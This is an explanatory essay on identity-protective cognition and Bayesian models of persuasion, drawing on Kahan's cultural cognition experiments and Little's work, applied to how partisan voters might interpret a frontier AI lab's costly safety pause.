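# When group identity limits the effect of a credible source, and what that means for an AI lab's pause

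## The claim and the ideas behind it

Identity-protective cognition is people's tendency to accept or dismiss evidence depending on whether it fits their group's beliefs. Legal scholars and psychologists developed the idea in the 2000s to explain why Americans disagree about facts, such as whether the climate is warming or whether guns make crime worse. It may limit a familiar rule of persuasion, that people trust a speaker more when his position surprises them or goes against his interests.

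A lab pause is a frontier AI developer's decision to stop or delay training or release on safety grounds. Suppose a company stops training its most advanced model, says it cannot yet make the system safe, and gives up several months of revenue. Two voters from different parties, either of whom could be the Republican, read about it. The first reasons that firms do not give up money without a good reason, and becomes more worried about AI. The second associates worry about AI with the other party and looks for another motive, such as publicity, favour with regulators, or a product that was already running late. If the second reaction is common, a pause will persuade fewer people than its cost would suggest. Calls in 2026 for slower AI development have made this a practical question.

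### Why a costly or surprising position usually persuades

Most people can't check a technical claim for themselves, so they rely on sources they find credible. Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale legal scholar Dan Kahan lists knowledge, honesty and shared interest as the qualities that make an expert credible. The first is expertise, and the other two make up trustworthiness. He also proposes the "cultural credibility heuristic", the hypothesis that people tend to see these qualities in speakers who seem to share their values.

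An unexpected source is a speaker whose position goes against what the audience expects from his group or interests. An oil executive's salary is enough to explain why he plays down climate change, but not why he would ask for a carbon tax, so when he asks for one, listeners have more reason to think he believes what he is saying. A costly signal works in a similar way. It is an act that people believe because someone who did not mean it would lose too much by doing it.

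The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In an invented example, a voter puts the odds at 1 to 4 that a company is sincerely alarmed about its own technology. She guesses that a sincere company would issue a worried statement with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.6, since statements are easy to issue. The ratio is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 4 and her confidence in the company's sincerity rises from 20% to about 27%. For a pause, she guesses 0.2 and 0.02. The ratio is then 10, so the odds become 10 to 4 and her confidence rises from 20% to about 71%. But these probabilities are her own guesses, and a voter who thinks insincere companies are almost as likely to pause as sincere ones will learn almost nothing from a pause.

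### Motivated reasoning and the defence of identity

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one. In the 1970s, critics attacked the idea, arguing that people who drew flattering conclusions about themselves might find those conclusions plausible given what they already believed, with no wish involved. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) answered that wishes influence which memories people search, which rules of inference they apply and how they evaluate what they find. For example, someone who wants to believe that he will do well at university recalls his past successes more readily than his failures, and does not notice that he has drawn on only part of what he knows.

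Kunda also argued that this bias has a limit. People try to build a case that would convince a dispassionate observer, and when they can't, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. If she is right, a voter who dislikes the news of a pause needs a reason to discount it, and the harder that reason is to find, the more the signal should affect him.

Kunda's account covers any wish. Research on self-affirmation, a theory Claude Steele proposed in 1988, focuses on the wish to see oneself as good and competent. Sherman and Cohen (2006), in *The Psychology of Self-Defense*, review the evidence that people have this wish and that their group memberships and political beliefs form part of their self-image. Evidence against such a belief then threatens the self-image, and people defend themselves by dismissing the evidence. The theory predicts that people should be less defensive if they can first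 shore up their self-image in some unrelated way.

In one experiment that Sherman and Cohen describe, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read a fabricated article attacking their own view. Some had first written about a personal value unrelated to politics, such as friendship or a sense of humour, and others about a neutral topic. Those who wrote about a neutral topic found flaws in the research, suspected the researchers of bias and kept their opinions. On both sides, those who wrote about a value criticised the research less, suspected the researchers less and moved towards the article's position. Suspecting researchers of bias is a judgment of source credibility. Writing about friendship gave readers no information about the death penalty or the researchers, so prior beliefs alone do not easily explain why it changed what they thought of the researchers.

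Affirming a personal value does not always reduce bias in how people judge evidence. In a pilot study reported in *Bridging the Partisan Divide* (Cohen, Sherman and colleagues, 2007), self-described patriots and "antipatriots" read a report critical of American foreign policy. When the experimenter wore a flag pin, affirmation removed the usual link between patriotism and hostility to the report. But when she wore a white lab coat and presented the study as one about rational judgment, the link remained whether or not participants had affirmed a value. Defence of identity therefore seems to account for some of the bias, but perhaps not all of it.

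The term "identity-protective cognition" comes from research on why white men in the United States rate most dangers, from pollution to handguns, lower than women and minorities do. Researchers had already named this pattern the "white-male effect". Differences in education or scientific knowledge could not explain it, since men and women differ even among scientists who specialise in risk assessment. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed that people dismiss claims that an activity is dangerous when that activity gives them status within their own way of life. The title of an earlier version of the paper used the phrase "cultural status anxiety".

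Their survey of 1,800 Americans fitted the proposal. Racial differences in how people perceived environmental risk disappeared once the researchers accounted for cultural values. The difference between men and women disappeared once they accounted for the extreme scepticism of white men with hierarchical values, and they found a similar pattern for guns. The Cultural Cognition Project, the research group around Kahan, later wrote that the white-male effect is really confined to white men who are both hierarchical and individualistic. Kahan and colleagues stressed that other groups face identity threats too, among them women, African Americans and white men with egalitarian values. A survey like this can show that beliefs about danger line up with values, but experiments are needed to show people dismissing evidence.

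Kahan argues that people may protect their group's beliefs at the expense of accuracy because a dissenting belief can alienate them from those they depend on for status and self-esteem, interfere with the group's practices, or make the whole group look foolish. He thinks this process is unconscious, so the second voter in the example above would sincerely say that he had weighed the news on its merits.

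### The two value scales, and how they differ from party

The cultural cognition research programme measures this tendency by cultural values rather than by party. Its scheme goes back to the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people notice dangers that discredit ways of life they oppose and overlook those that would discredit their own. Early attempts to test this used a separate scale for each outlook, so one person could score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. Kahan and his collaborators replaced these with two continuous scales that together give each person a single position.

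The first scale, from hierarchy to egalitarianism, measures whether a person thinks that roles, goods and authority should depend on distinctions such as sex, rank and seniority. Respondents say how far they agree with statements such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." The second scale, from individualism to communitarianism, measures whether a person thinks that people should fend for themselves or that society should look after them and may restrict them for the common good. A typical item is "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." Crossing the two scales gives four quadrants. In the American disputes over climate change and air pollution, the opposing camps are usually hierarchical individualists, who tend to see little danger, and egalitarian communitarians, who tend to see a great deal.

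The scales overlap with politics, but less than these items might suggest. The Cultural Cognition Project (2011) reported correlations with conservatism of about 0.4 for hierarchy and 0.25 for individualism. Squared, these mean that conservatism shares about 16% of its variation with hierarchy and 6% with individualism. A voter who wants the government to meet everyone's basic needs but thinks the women's movement has gone too far is a hierarchical communitarian, though he may look like a moderate on a left-right scale. The Project also found that party and ideology predict beliefs about risk well only among people who know a lot about politics, while the cultural scales predict them even among people who know little.

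A Cultural Cognition Project (2011) post treats cultural and ideological scales alike as tools for measuring something nobody observes directly. The Project's *Cultural vs. ideological cognition, part 3* disavows the slogan that culture "dominates" ideology, and the group did not claim that culture is the real cause and party an illusion. That position is sensible, but it means that an experiment that sorts its subjects by cultural values gives only indirect evidence about Republicans and Democrats, so the cultural and party labels should not be used interchangeably.

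A party cue is information about where a party or its leader stands on an issue. Partisan coding is the process by which a position or speaker comes to be seen as belonging to one party. Until an issue has been coded this way, voters have no party position on it to protect. *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* makes the same point about culture, arguing that conflict over facts arises when competing views of them become fused with people's identities, and that on such issues the people best at avoiding scientific misconceptions are also the most polarised.

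### Four versions of the limit

The claim that group identity limits the effect of a credible source can mean at least four things. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to read about a lab's pause or about something unrelated, then ask everyone to rate the danger of AI from 0 to 100. Among people whose group the message does not threaten, those who read about the pause rate the danger 10 points higher than those who didn't. The table shows what the researchers might find among people whose group the message does threaten. All of these numbers are invented.

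| Version | Effect in the threatened group | What the data must also show |
|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | +4 points | The gap between +10 and +4 is larger than chance would produce |
| No effect | 0 points | The margin of error is narrow enough to exclude any effect worth having |
| Backlash | −4 points | The whole margin of error lies below zero |
| Reclassification | Any of the above | Readers are less likely than non-readers to count the speaker as one of their own |

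Attenuation means that a persuasive effect has the same direction in two groups but is smaller in one of them, so the pause still works on that group, only less well. "No effect" is a stronger claim and takes a large study to support, because a small one can easily miss an effect of 4 points. Backlash means that a message moves an audience away from the position it argues for. It is the only one of the three outcomes in which the company would have persuaded the group better by keeping quiet.

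Backlash is also the easiest effect to infer by mistake. If both groups start at 50, and one rises to 60 while the other rises to 54, they have moved further apart although the message persuaded both. Even when groups do move in opposite directions, the cause may not be backlash against the speaker. In a study of nanotechnology that Kahan describes, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians who had received no information held similar views, with about 61% judging the benefits greater than the risks. After reading balanced information, the estimated shares were 86% and 23%, respectively. But that information included arguments on both sides, so those who turned against the technology were moving towards one side of what they had read. The study is good evidence that values affect how people interpret information about an unfamiliar subject, but it does not show people moving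 away from a credible speaker's position.

Reclassification affects the speaker's standing with the audience. Other Republicans may see a Republican senator who praises the pause as no longer quite one of them, and Democrats may see a Democratic senator who mocks it the same way. Cohen and colleagues note that people who are open to identity-challenging information risk rejection by those who share their identity. Speakers who present such information plausibly run a similar risk, but that is only a guess. Researchers can detect reclassification only if they ask about the speaker as well as about AI. The damage might also come later, if fewer people listen when the senator speaks on another issue.

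All four versions assume that survey answers measure beliefs, but they don't always. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan examined responses to the true-or-false statement that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Among people with average scientific understanding, about 80% of the less religious were likely to answer "true", against about 30% of the more religious. The difference disappeared when the statement began with "according to the theory of evolution". The more religious respondents knew the scientific position, but had answered the original question in a way that expressed their identity. The same could happen with a question about the danger of AI if opinions on AI became a sign of party loyalty. A credible source might then appear to have no effect only because people were using their answers to show which side they were on.

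### A threat in the message and a threat in the speaker

A group may feel threatened by what someone says or by who is saying it. One experiment in Kahan's chapter tested the effect of the message alone. Two groups read versions of a newspaper article in which the same panel of scientists reported that the earth is warming, that humans are the cause, and that the consequences will be catastrophic. The panel recommended stricter pollution controls in one version and more nuclear power in the other. Individualists and hierarchists were significantly more likely to believe the findings when the panel recommended nuclear power, although the remedy has no bearing on whether the planet is warming.

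A study of 1,500 Americans tested how the speaker's identity affects disagreement over the vaccine against HPV, the sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Some participants read unattributed arguments for and against the vaccine. Others read the same arguments attributed to fictional professors, whose photographs and book titles signaled their cultural values. How much participants with different cultural values disagreed depended heavily on which professor made which argument.

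A lab's pause could pose either threat. If the company announces the pause with a call for regulation, the message may threaten voters whose side opposes regulation. If it asks the public to let AI firms police themselves, the message may threaten voters whose side distrusts large corporations. And if its executives are known donors to one party, supporters of the other may discount whatever the company does. A different proposal might help with the first problem, but the second needs a different messenger. The two problems can also combine. In a 2011 experiment by Kahan and two co-authors, readers were far less willing to call the same scientist an expert when his conclusion went against their group.

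## Theory: three ways identity could cancel a costly signal

A pause is evidence about whether the company is sincere and whether AI is dangerous. A sincere company can still be mistaken, so a voter who believes the company is sincere must still decide how worried to be about AI. Group identity could keep a pause from affecting that decision in three ways. First, she may distrust the company and reason correctly from that distrust. Second, she may unknowingly judge how strong the evidence from the pause is by whether it suits her group. Third, she may stand to lose more by disagreeing with her friends than by being wrong about AI.

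### Updating in odds form

Bayes' theorem is the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before she sees the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterwards. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises her confidence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

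In an example with invented numbers, a viewer of the evening news thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI poses a serious danger, which is odds of 1 to 4. She believes that a lab would pause with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so hearing of a pause multiplies her odds by 4, to 1 to 1, and raises her belief to 50%.

If a lab carries on, her belief that the danger is real should fall from 20% to about 14%, because she estimates that a lab would carry on with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.9 if it is not. She expects a pause 16% of the time, and her beliefs after the two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, average to the 20% she started with. The political scientist Andrew Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves the general result that no speaker can raise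 a rational audience's belief on average, because if one message raises it, some other message, or silence, would have lowered it. This also applies to people who already fear AI. Someone who grows more worried whenever a lab pauses, but no less worried whenever a lab presses ahead, is not following Bayes' theorem.

How far a viewer moves also depends on where she starts. A viewer who begins at 1% and gives the pause the same ratio of 4 ends at about 4%. Her belief rises 3 points, compared with 30 for the other viewer, although both gave the evidence the same weight.

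### Distrust of the speaker

If talk is free and a speaker wants to be believed whether or not his claim is true, a rational audience ignores him, because he would say the same thing either way. A costly signal can be credible, but only under a condition that Little sets out in a simple model. Suppose being believed is worth 1 to the speaker, and sending the signal costs him *c*₁ if his claim is true and *c*₀ if it is false. The signal can separate honest speakers from dishonest ones if *c*₁ ≤ 1 ≤ *c*₀, because then it is worth sending only when the claim is true. A high cost is therefore not enough on its own, because the signal must cost more when the claim is false than when it is true.

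A pause could plausibly meet this condition. Any lab that pauses loses revenue, but only a lab with a dangerous system might also avoid a disaster. But the condition fails if the lab expects another reward, such as favour with a government, that it would get whether or not the danger is real.

Little finds that even when the condition holds, the model always has a second equilibrium, a stable pattern in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. In this one, nobody sends the signal, and the audience would act no differently if somebody did. So theory does not guarantee that an expensive pause will persuade even a perfectly rational public, because people also have to expect pauses to mean something.

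Now consider a second viewer, who also starts at 20% but is 80% sure that the lab is the kind that would pause for political reasons. She thinks such a lab would pause with probability 0.4 whether or not the danger is real. If the lab is not of that kind, she agrees with the first viewer about how it would behave. Her two probabilities are then:

- if the danger is real: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.40
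- if it is not: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

The ratio is about 1.18, so her belief rises from 20% to about 23%. That is the correct update given her suspicion. If the suspicion is well founded, 23% is the right answer and the first viewer updated too much.

The news also changes her opinion of the lab, and by more than it changes her opinion of AI. She estimates that a politically motivated lab pauses 40% of the time and any other lab 16% of the time, so after the news she is about 91% sure that the motive was political. Supporters of either party could reach this conclusion. A Republican might suspect a lab of courting Democrats who want regulation, and a Democrat might suspect it of helping a Republican administration argue that firms can police themselves.

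People seem to draw conclusions about a source from the strength of its message. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) asked 847 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. For each extra percentage point of agreement, belief in human-caused climate change rose by 0.24 points on average, and participants rated the scientists in the majority as both more skilled (by 0.15 points) and more biased (by 0.11). Near-unanimity could mean that the experts had found the truth or that they were all on the same side. For about a quarter of participants, more agreement lowered belief on average. Republicans and Democrats started from very different views but updated in broadly similar ways.

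The levels of agreement were hypothetical, and in another sample of 1,446 people, agreement affected perceived skill but had little effect on perceived bias. Still, people could interpret a costly signal in the same two ways as near-unanimity, taking a larger sacrifice to mean either that the lab is more convinced or that it expects a larger hidden reward. Orchinik and colleagues also found that a paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief by about 2.4 points beyond the effect of the consensus figures. If distrust is what weakens a pause's effect, information about the lab may help as much as information about AI.

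### Weighing evidence by whether it suits the group

Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, also starts from Bayes' theorem, under which people multiply their prior odds by the likelihood ratio. The theorem does not specify how to work out that ratio. Kahan adds that someone who wants the truth must use criteria that do not depend on what she already believes and that would lead her towards the truth. In politically motivated reasoning, she instead bases the ratio on how accepting the evidence would affect the match between her beliefs and her group's.

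A third viewer, who associates worry about AI with an opposing group, gives the pause a ratio of 1 and stays at 20%. He differs from the suspicious viewer in how he would treat other evidence. If the same lab resumed training and announced that its system was safe, he might find the announcement quite convincing. Conversely, someone whose group fears AI could give the pause a ratio of 10 and dismiss a favourable safety audit.

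Kahan distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which a person sets the ratio by her existing belief. A man who is sure that humans are not changing the climate may conclude from a contrary report by the National Academy of Sciences that its members are not experts after all. The two biases usually look the same, because a person's group has also shaped her existing beliefs. Researchers can tell them apart when a subject is so new that people have no existing belief about it, or when something changes what the evidence means for the group. Kahan's example is an experiment on geoengineering, the use of technology to counteract warming. People with pro-market views gave evidence of climate change more credit after reading about geoengineering, which might make limits on emissions unnecessary. Among people with anti-market views, those who read about geoengineering gave the evidence less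 credit than those who read about the need for stricter limits. Nobody's earlier beliefs about the climate had changed, so confirmation bias would not predict either result.

The distinction matters for AI because many people have no firm opinion about its dangers. Confirmation bias would therefore have little effect on them, but politically motivated reasoning could begin as soon as they learned which side was supposed to be worried.

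Kahan presents his model as a diagram and does not specify how far group loyalty moves the ratio. Loyalty could move it to 1, which would cancel the signal, or from 4 to 2, which would only weaken it. This vagueness is common. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, observes that most theories of motivated reasoning exist only in words, and offers a computational model.

Kahan's account does not single out one party. Other scholars have argued for an "asymmetry thesis", that the political right is more prone to biased reasoning. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, calls the evidence for this weak, partly because much of it relies on people's own reports of how they think. His one experiment on the question found the bias equally strong on both sides, though he regards the matter as unresolved.

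### The social cost of a belief

Kahan argues that people weigh evidence this way because it serves them well, an explanation he calls expressive rationality. According to a Cultural Cognition Project post, a factual mistake about climate change does an ordinary person no harm, because nothing she does as a voter, consumer or participant in debate will change the climate or climate policy. But if she disagrees with her group, she can lose its support.

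To illustrate the size of the imbalance, suppose that good AI policy is worth $100,000 to a voter over her lifetime, and that her opinion has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether she gets it. Being right is then worth one cent to her, which is less than it is worth to her to avoid a single unpleasant dinner with her family.

Kahan (2017) argues in *The expressive rationality of inaccurate perceptions* that it is a mistake to equate rationality with forming accurate beliefs. The beliefs may well be false, but the person holding them may still be pursuing her own ends sensibly. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Is politically motivated reasoning rational?* compares what happens when everyone does this to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everybody worse off. A democracy then takes longer to recognise a shared danger, and no individual gains anything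 by being the first to change.

If this is right, people who reason well should use their skill to defend their group's position, and so should disagree more than people who reason badly. Kahan tested this by giving people a short test of reflective thinking and telling some that believers in climate change score higher on it, and others that sceptics do. People thought better of the test when they believed their own side did well on it, and this effect was largest among those with the highest scores. But *Bayesian or biased?* found in another experiment that more analytic people ended up closer to an unbiased Bayesian answer.

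Setting the cost of error at zero also ignores other people, because the one-cent figure counts only the voter's own gain. If she cares about 300 million others who would each gain $100,000, the same tiny chance of deciding the matter is worth $3 million to them in total. Few people care about strangers as much as themselves, but even slight concern could outweigh an unpleasant dinner. Expressive rationality is therefore most convincing as an account of people who do not think their political opinions have consequences, which may be most people most of the time.

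The theory also implies that people should reason differently when their errors would harm them. Kahan describes a study in which ordinary people and law students interpreted ambiguous statutes in ways that suited their cultural values, while judges and lawyers did not. He attributes the difference to professional training, which he expects to protect people from this bias only within their own field. By the same logic, an insurer or a safety engineer might respond to a lab's pause even if voters did not.

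Money seems to have a similar effect. In several experiments, partisans disagreed less about facts when researchers paid them for correct answers. John Bullock and three co-authors concluded that the gap between the parties may be "more illusory than real". Kahan thinks the paid answers are the artificial ones, because nobody pays voters to be right. Both could be correct, since payment may reveal that people have taken in more than they admit, while their unpaid answers may better predict how they will talk and vote.

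That possibility separates the social cost of a belief from biased weighing of evidence. Kahan treats the social cost as the reason for the bias, so in his account the two normally go together. But a person could think the pause was significant, say so to a researcher who paid her, and still tell her friends it was a stunt. The signal would then have persuaded her without changing anything she does in public. Kahan argues that everyone uses reason both to learn what scientists know and to be a certain kind of person, as his religious respondents did when asked about evolution.

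### When a larger cost helps

A lab that wanted to persuade doubters might try a longer and more expensive pause. Suppose the extra expense halves the probability that an ordinary lab would pause, to 0.2 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not. For a lab with political motives, the favour it hopes to win is no longer worth the money, so its probability of pausing falls from 0.4 to 0.01 whether or not the danger is real. The table compares the two pauses, again with invented numbers. All four viewers start at 20%.

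| Viewer | Ratio, ordinary pause | Belief afterwards | Ratio, costlier pause | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the lab | 4 | 50% | 4 | 50% |
| 80% sure the lab is political | 1.18 | 23% | 2.67 | 40% |
| Certain the lab is political | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Refuses the evidence | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |

The ordinary pause raised suspicion from 80% to 91% in the viewer who already leaned toward the political motive, but the costlier pause lowers it to about 33%, because a political lab would almost never have gone so far. This improvement depends on the kind of cost. If the extra expense had halved every probability, including the political lab's, her ratio would have stayed at 1.18. A pause that angered the politicians the lab seemed to be courting could therefore reduce her suspicion more than one that lost twice as much money. No pause can change the mind of a viewer who is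 certain of the political motive, because she gives every other explanation a probability of zero.

For someone who weighs evidence by whether it suits his group, the cost of a pause has little effect, because he was not using the lab's incentives to judge how strong the evidence was. The cost might have some effect if Kunda is right that people need a plausible excuse for rejecting unwelcome evidence. A pause that no political motive could explain would take away the easiest excuse, but he could still say that the company was sincere but incompetent, or that its engineers had spread panic among themselves.

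Making the pause more costly for the lab also doesn't help much when the obstacle is social, because the viewer still faces the social consequences of disagreeing with her friends. The Cultural Cognition Project argues that this incentive can change only if something outside alters the link between holding a position and belonging to a group. A very large pause could even strengthen that link if it drew so much attention that party leaders felt they had to take sides.

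### The Bayesian objection and Kahan's reply

A survey would have trouble showing which kind of viewer is common, because their answers would look almost the same. The suspicious viewer ends at 23% and the one who refuses the evidence at 20%. If answers vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 points, a study would need roughly 1,300 people who had read about the pause and 1,300 who had not to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small. Even a perfect survey could not separate the last two rows of the table, since their numbers are identical. Asking people for their reasons may not help either, because all three kinds of viewer could say that the lab paused for political reasons.

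*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) turns this difficulty into a general argument. It shows that, in one natural model of people who want both to be accurate and to reach a certain conclusion, each person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person without that wish who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. Suppose that a man's honest odds of serious danger are 1 to 4, but his wish for AI to be safe always divides his odds by 4, so he reports 1 to 16. After a pause with a likelihood ratio of 4, his honest odds are 1 to 1, and he reports 1 to 4. A Bayesian who sincerely started at 1 to 16 would also end at 1 to 4. Little concludes that comparing how different parties respond to information cannot reveal whether any of them is engaged in motivated reasoning.

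This means that a whole class of evidence cannot show whether people are biased. Distrust may itself be a product of wishful thinking. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* gives the example of a voter who wants to think well of a politician and whose beliefs about him depend on what she thinks of the newspapers that report on him. Her wish about the politician can distort her view of the newspapers. In the same way, someone who wants AI to be safe might come to believe sincerely that labs pause for political reasons. He could then update perfectly on new evidence and still never reach the truth.

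Kahan accepts part of the objection. He imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study on climate change and all give it a likelihood ratio of 3. One Republican is so sceptical that she moves only from 1% to 3%. The other two had already taken the study into account, so they do not move. None of the Democrats had seen it, and one of them goes from 33% to 60%. The gap between the party averages grows from about 38 points to 55, although nobody has treated the evidence unfairly. A survey taken after a well-publicised pause could mislead in the same way if one party's supporters had already heard the news.

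In his blog post *“Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm” (PMRP)*, Kahan replies that better experiments avoid the problem and that critics should concentrate on those. He dismisses studies that only show people failing to change their minds. He also rejects studies that give each side a different piece of unwelcome evidence, because nobody can tell whether the two pieces are equally strong. He says researchers should instead give everyone the same evidence, vary what it means for their group, and see whether they weigh it differently. In one such experiment, people watched a film of a protest. Some believed that the protesters opposed abortion, and others believed that they were gay-rights advocates. Viewers with opposing values disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and screamed at passers-by, and viewers with the same values gave different accounts depending on which protest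 they thought they were watching.

Kahan also denies that calling people Bayesian clears them of bias. Someone who sets the likelihood ratio entirely by what he already believes doesn't violate Bayes' theorem, yet no amount of valid evidence will correct him. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Bayesian disagreement must be harmless, but it is less effective against Little's point, because changing what evidence means for a group often changes what a reasonable person can infer from it. A viewer who sincerely expects one kind of protester to be more aggressive will see more aggression in an ambiguous film of them. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) similarly argue that people who sincerely think their party supports better policies have good reason to be swayed by its endorsement of one.

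Experiments that hold the evidence fixed are therefore stronger than simple comparisons of the parties, but they do not fully rule out honest distrust. Researchers have since tried to rule it out in two ways. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, uses messages from which a Bayesian should learn nothing about whether the source is truthful. Little and Nunnari change only the order in which people receive information.

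## Experiments that vary the expert's conclusion or cultural identity

Kahan and several co-authors ran three experiments, each changing only one feature of the news. In one they changed an expert's conclusion, in another who made an argument, and in the third the policy people read about just before seeing some evidence. A separate team showed people the same graph with different messengers.

### The same credentials, opposite conclusions

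Many people say they follow the experts, yet they disagree about what the experts think. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested whether cultural values could explain this disagreement in disputes over climate change, nuclear waste disposal, and the effect of letting people carry concealed handguns. People's beliefs about whether scientists agree on these questions varied with their values.

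To study how such beliefs might form, the researchers invented authors with the credentials of elite academics. Some participants saw an author say that the risk was high, and others saw the same author say that it was low. Everyone then judged whether he was an expert. Hierarchical individualists were more likely to call him an expert when he said the risk was low, and egalitarian communitarians were more likely to do so when he said it was high. His degrees and post were the same in both versions, so participants must have used his conclusion to judge his expertise.

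A habit like this can distort a person's view of a whole field. Suppose that 100 scientists have written about some danger and 90 of them think it serious. One reader accepts them all as experts and finds 90% agreement. Another accepts nine in ten of those who think the danger slight, but only two in ten of those who think it serious. He counts 9 experts on one side and 18 on the other, and concludes that a third of experts see little to worry about. He can say in good faith that he respects science and that the scientists are divided. (Whether it helps to tell him the true figure is a separate dispute.)

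The experiment measured how participants rated the author's expertise, not whether he changed their minds about the risk. A participant could rate him poorly and still become slightly more worried, or rate him highly and be no more worried than before. The result therefore cannot show whether an unwelcome conclusion weakens an expert's influence, eliminates it or causes a backlash. It also doesn't establish why participants gave the author lower ratings, and critics argue that participants' prior beliefs explain the results.

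### Four invented professors and a vaccine

The vaccine experiment varied the speaker and measured beliefs about risk. In 2007, American states were debating whether to require schoolgirls to have the HPV vaccine. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010) expected hierarchical people to see danger in the programme because it seemed to condone sex outside traditional norms, and individualists to see danger in it because it interfered with private decisions. They expected egalitarian communitarians, who had neither reason to object, to see mostly benefits.

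The sample was 1,538 American adults. One group of 254 gave their opinions without reading any arguments. Another 252 first read two short arguments, side by side, from unnamed policy experts. One expert argued for vaccination on the grounds that the vaccine protected against the types of virus behind 70% of the cancers HPV causes, and that the Food and Drug Administration had certified it as safe. The other argued against it on the grounds that vaccinated girls would feel protected and take more sexual risks, and that approved medicines sometimes turn out to have dangerous side effects. The remaining 1,032 people read the same two arguments, but each appeared below a photograph of a professor and a list of his books.

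The researchers invented the professors' books and used pretests to match them with photographs. In a first round of pretests, people looked at a photograph and guessed how the man in it would answer the questions on the two value scales. In later rounds, they also saw a list of his books. The researchers adjusted the combinations until people reliably placed the four men in four different quadrants. The hierarchical individualist had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*. The egalitarian communitarian's books included *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia* and *People Before Profit!* The researchers used only white men so that differences in race or sex would not affect how credible the professors seemed.

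Any professor could make either argument against any of the other three, which gave twelve pairings, and each participant saw one at random. The researchers then worked out how close each participant was to each of the two speakers. They treated the two value scales as the axes of a map and measured the straight-line distance between the participant's position and the position people attributed to the professor. Each participant's score was

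cultural affinity = distance to the vaccine's supporter − distance to its opponent

A positive score means the participant's values are closer to those of the man arguing against the vaccine. If shared values make a speaker more persuasive, people with higher scores should see more risk, whatever their own values are.

The table shows estimates for a typical member of each group on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher numbers mean more perceived risk relative to benefit.

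| What people read | Hierarchical individualist | Egalitarian communitarian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments from unnamed experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Expected pairing: the speaker who shares their values makes the argument they tend to accept | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both speakers equally close to them | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Unexpected pairing: the speaker who shares their values makes the argument they tend to reject | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

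Balanced arguments alone widened the gap from 0.16 to 0.57, and the expected pairing widened it to 0.83. In the unexpected pairing, with the hierarchical individualist defending the vaccine and the egalitarian communitarian attacking it, the gap fell to 0.16, too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern was similar for hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists, who were 0.62 apart in the expected pairing and 0.04 apart in the unexpected one.

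The last three rows of the table are predictions from a statistical model. The study had twelve pairings, so only about 86 people saw each one, and only some of them belonged to the groups in the table. Kahan and colleagues therefore pooled everyone who saw a professor and fitted a regression, which estimates how much each factor affects the answers. The predictions are fairly uncertain. The unexpected pairing narrowed the gap by 0.67 compared with the expected one, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.1. The people who saw professors also took part in a separate, later wave of the study, so the first two rows are not strictly comparable with the last three.

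### Why the vaccine result cuts both ways

The expected pairing resembles most political arguments, in which people usually hear the case they already favour from someone like themselves and the opposing case from someone unlike themselves. If that pairing widens disagreement even when both sides read identical words, it helps explain why a credible expert might make little difference to a divided public.

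But in the unexpected pairing, both groups were willing to listen to an unwelcome argument from someone who shared their values, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reject any message that threatens their group. The case for the vaccine was the same in both pairings, and so, presumably, was whatever hierarchical individualists found threatening in it. Yet their estimated risk score was 3.27 when the man who shared their values argued against the vaccine and 2.93 when he argued for it. Egalitarian communitarians' score differed by about the same amount in the opposite direction, rising from 2.44 in the expected pairing to 2.77 in the unexpected one.

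The result supports the conclusion that shared values make a speaker more persuasive, including when his message is unwelcome, but the experiment cannot show that surprise mattered. In the unexpected pairing, both professors were arguing against type, so any extra weight people give to speakers who do that would have largely cancelled out. The statistical model also assumed that closeness has the same effect whichever side a speaker takes. Compared with two equally close speakers, an ally opposing the vaccine raised a hierarchical individualist's score by 0.17, and an ally supporting it lowered the score by 0.17, but the model would have produced that symmetry whatever the data.

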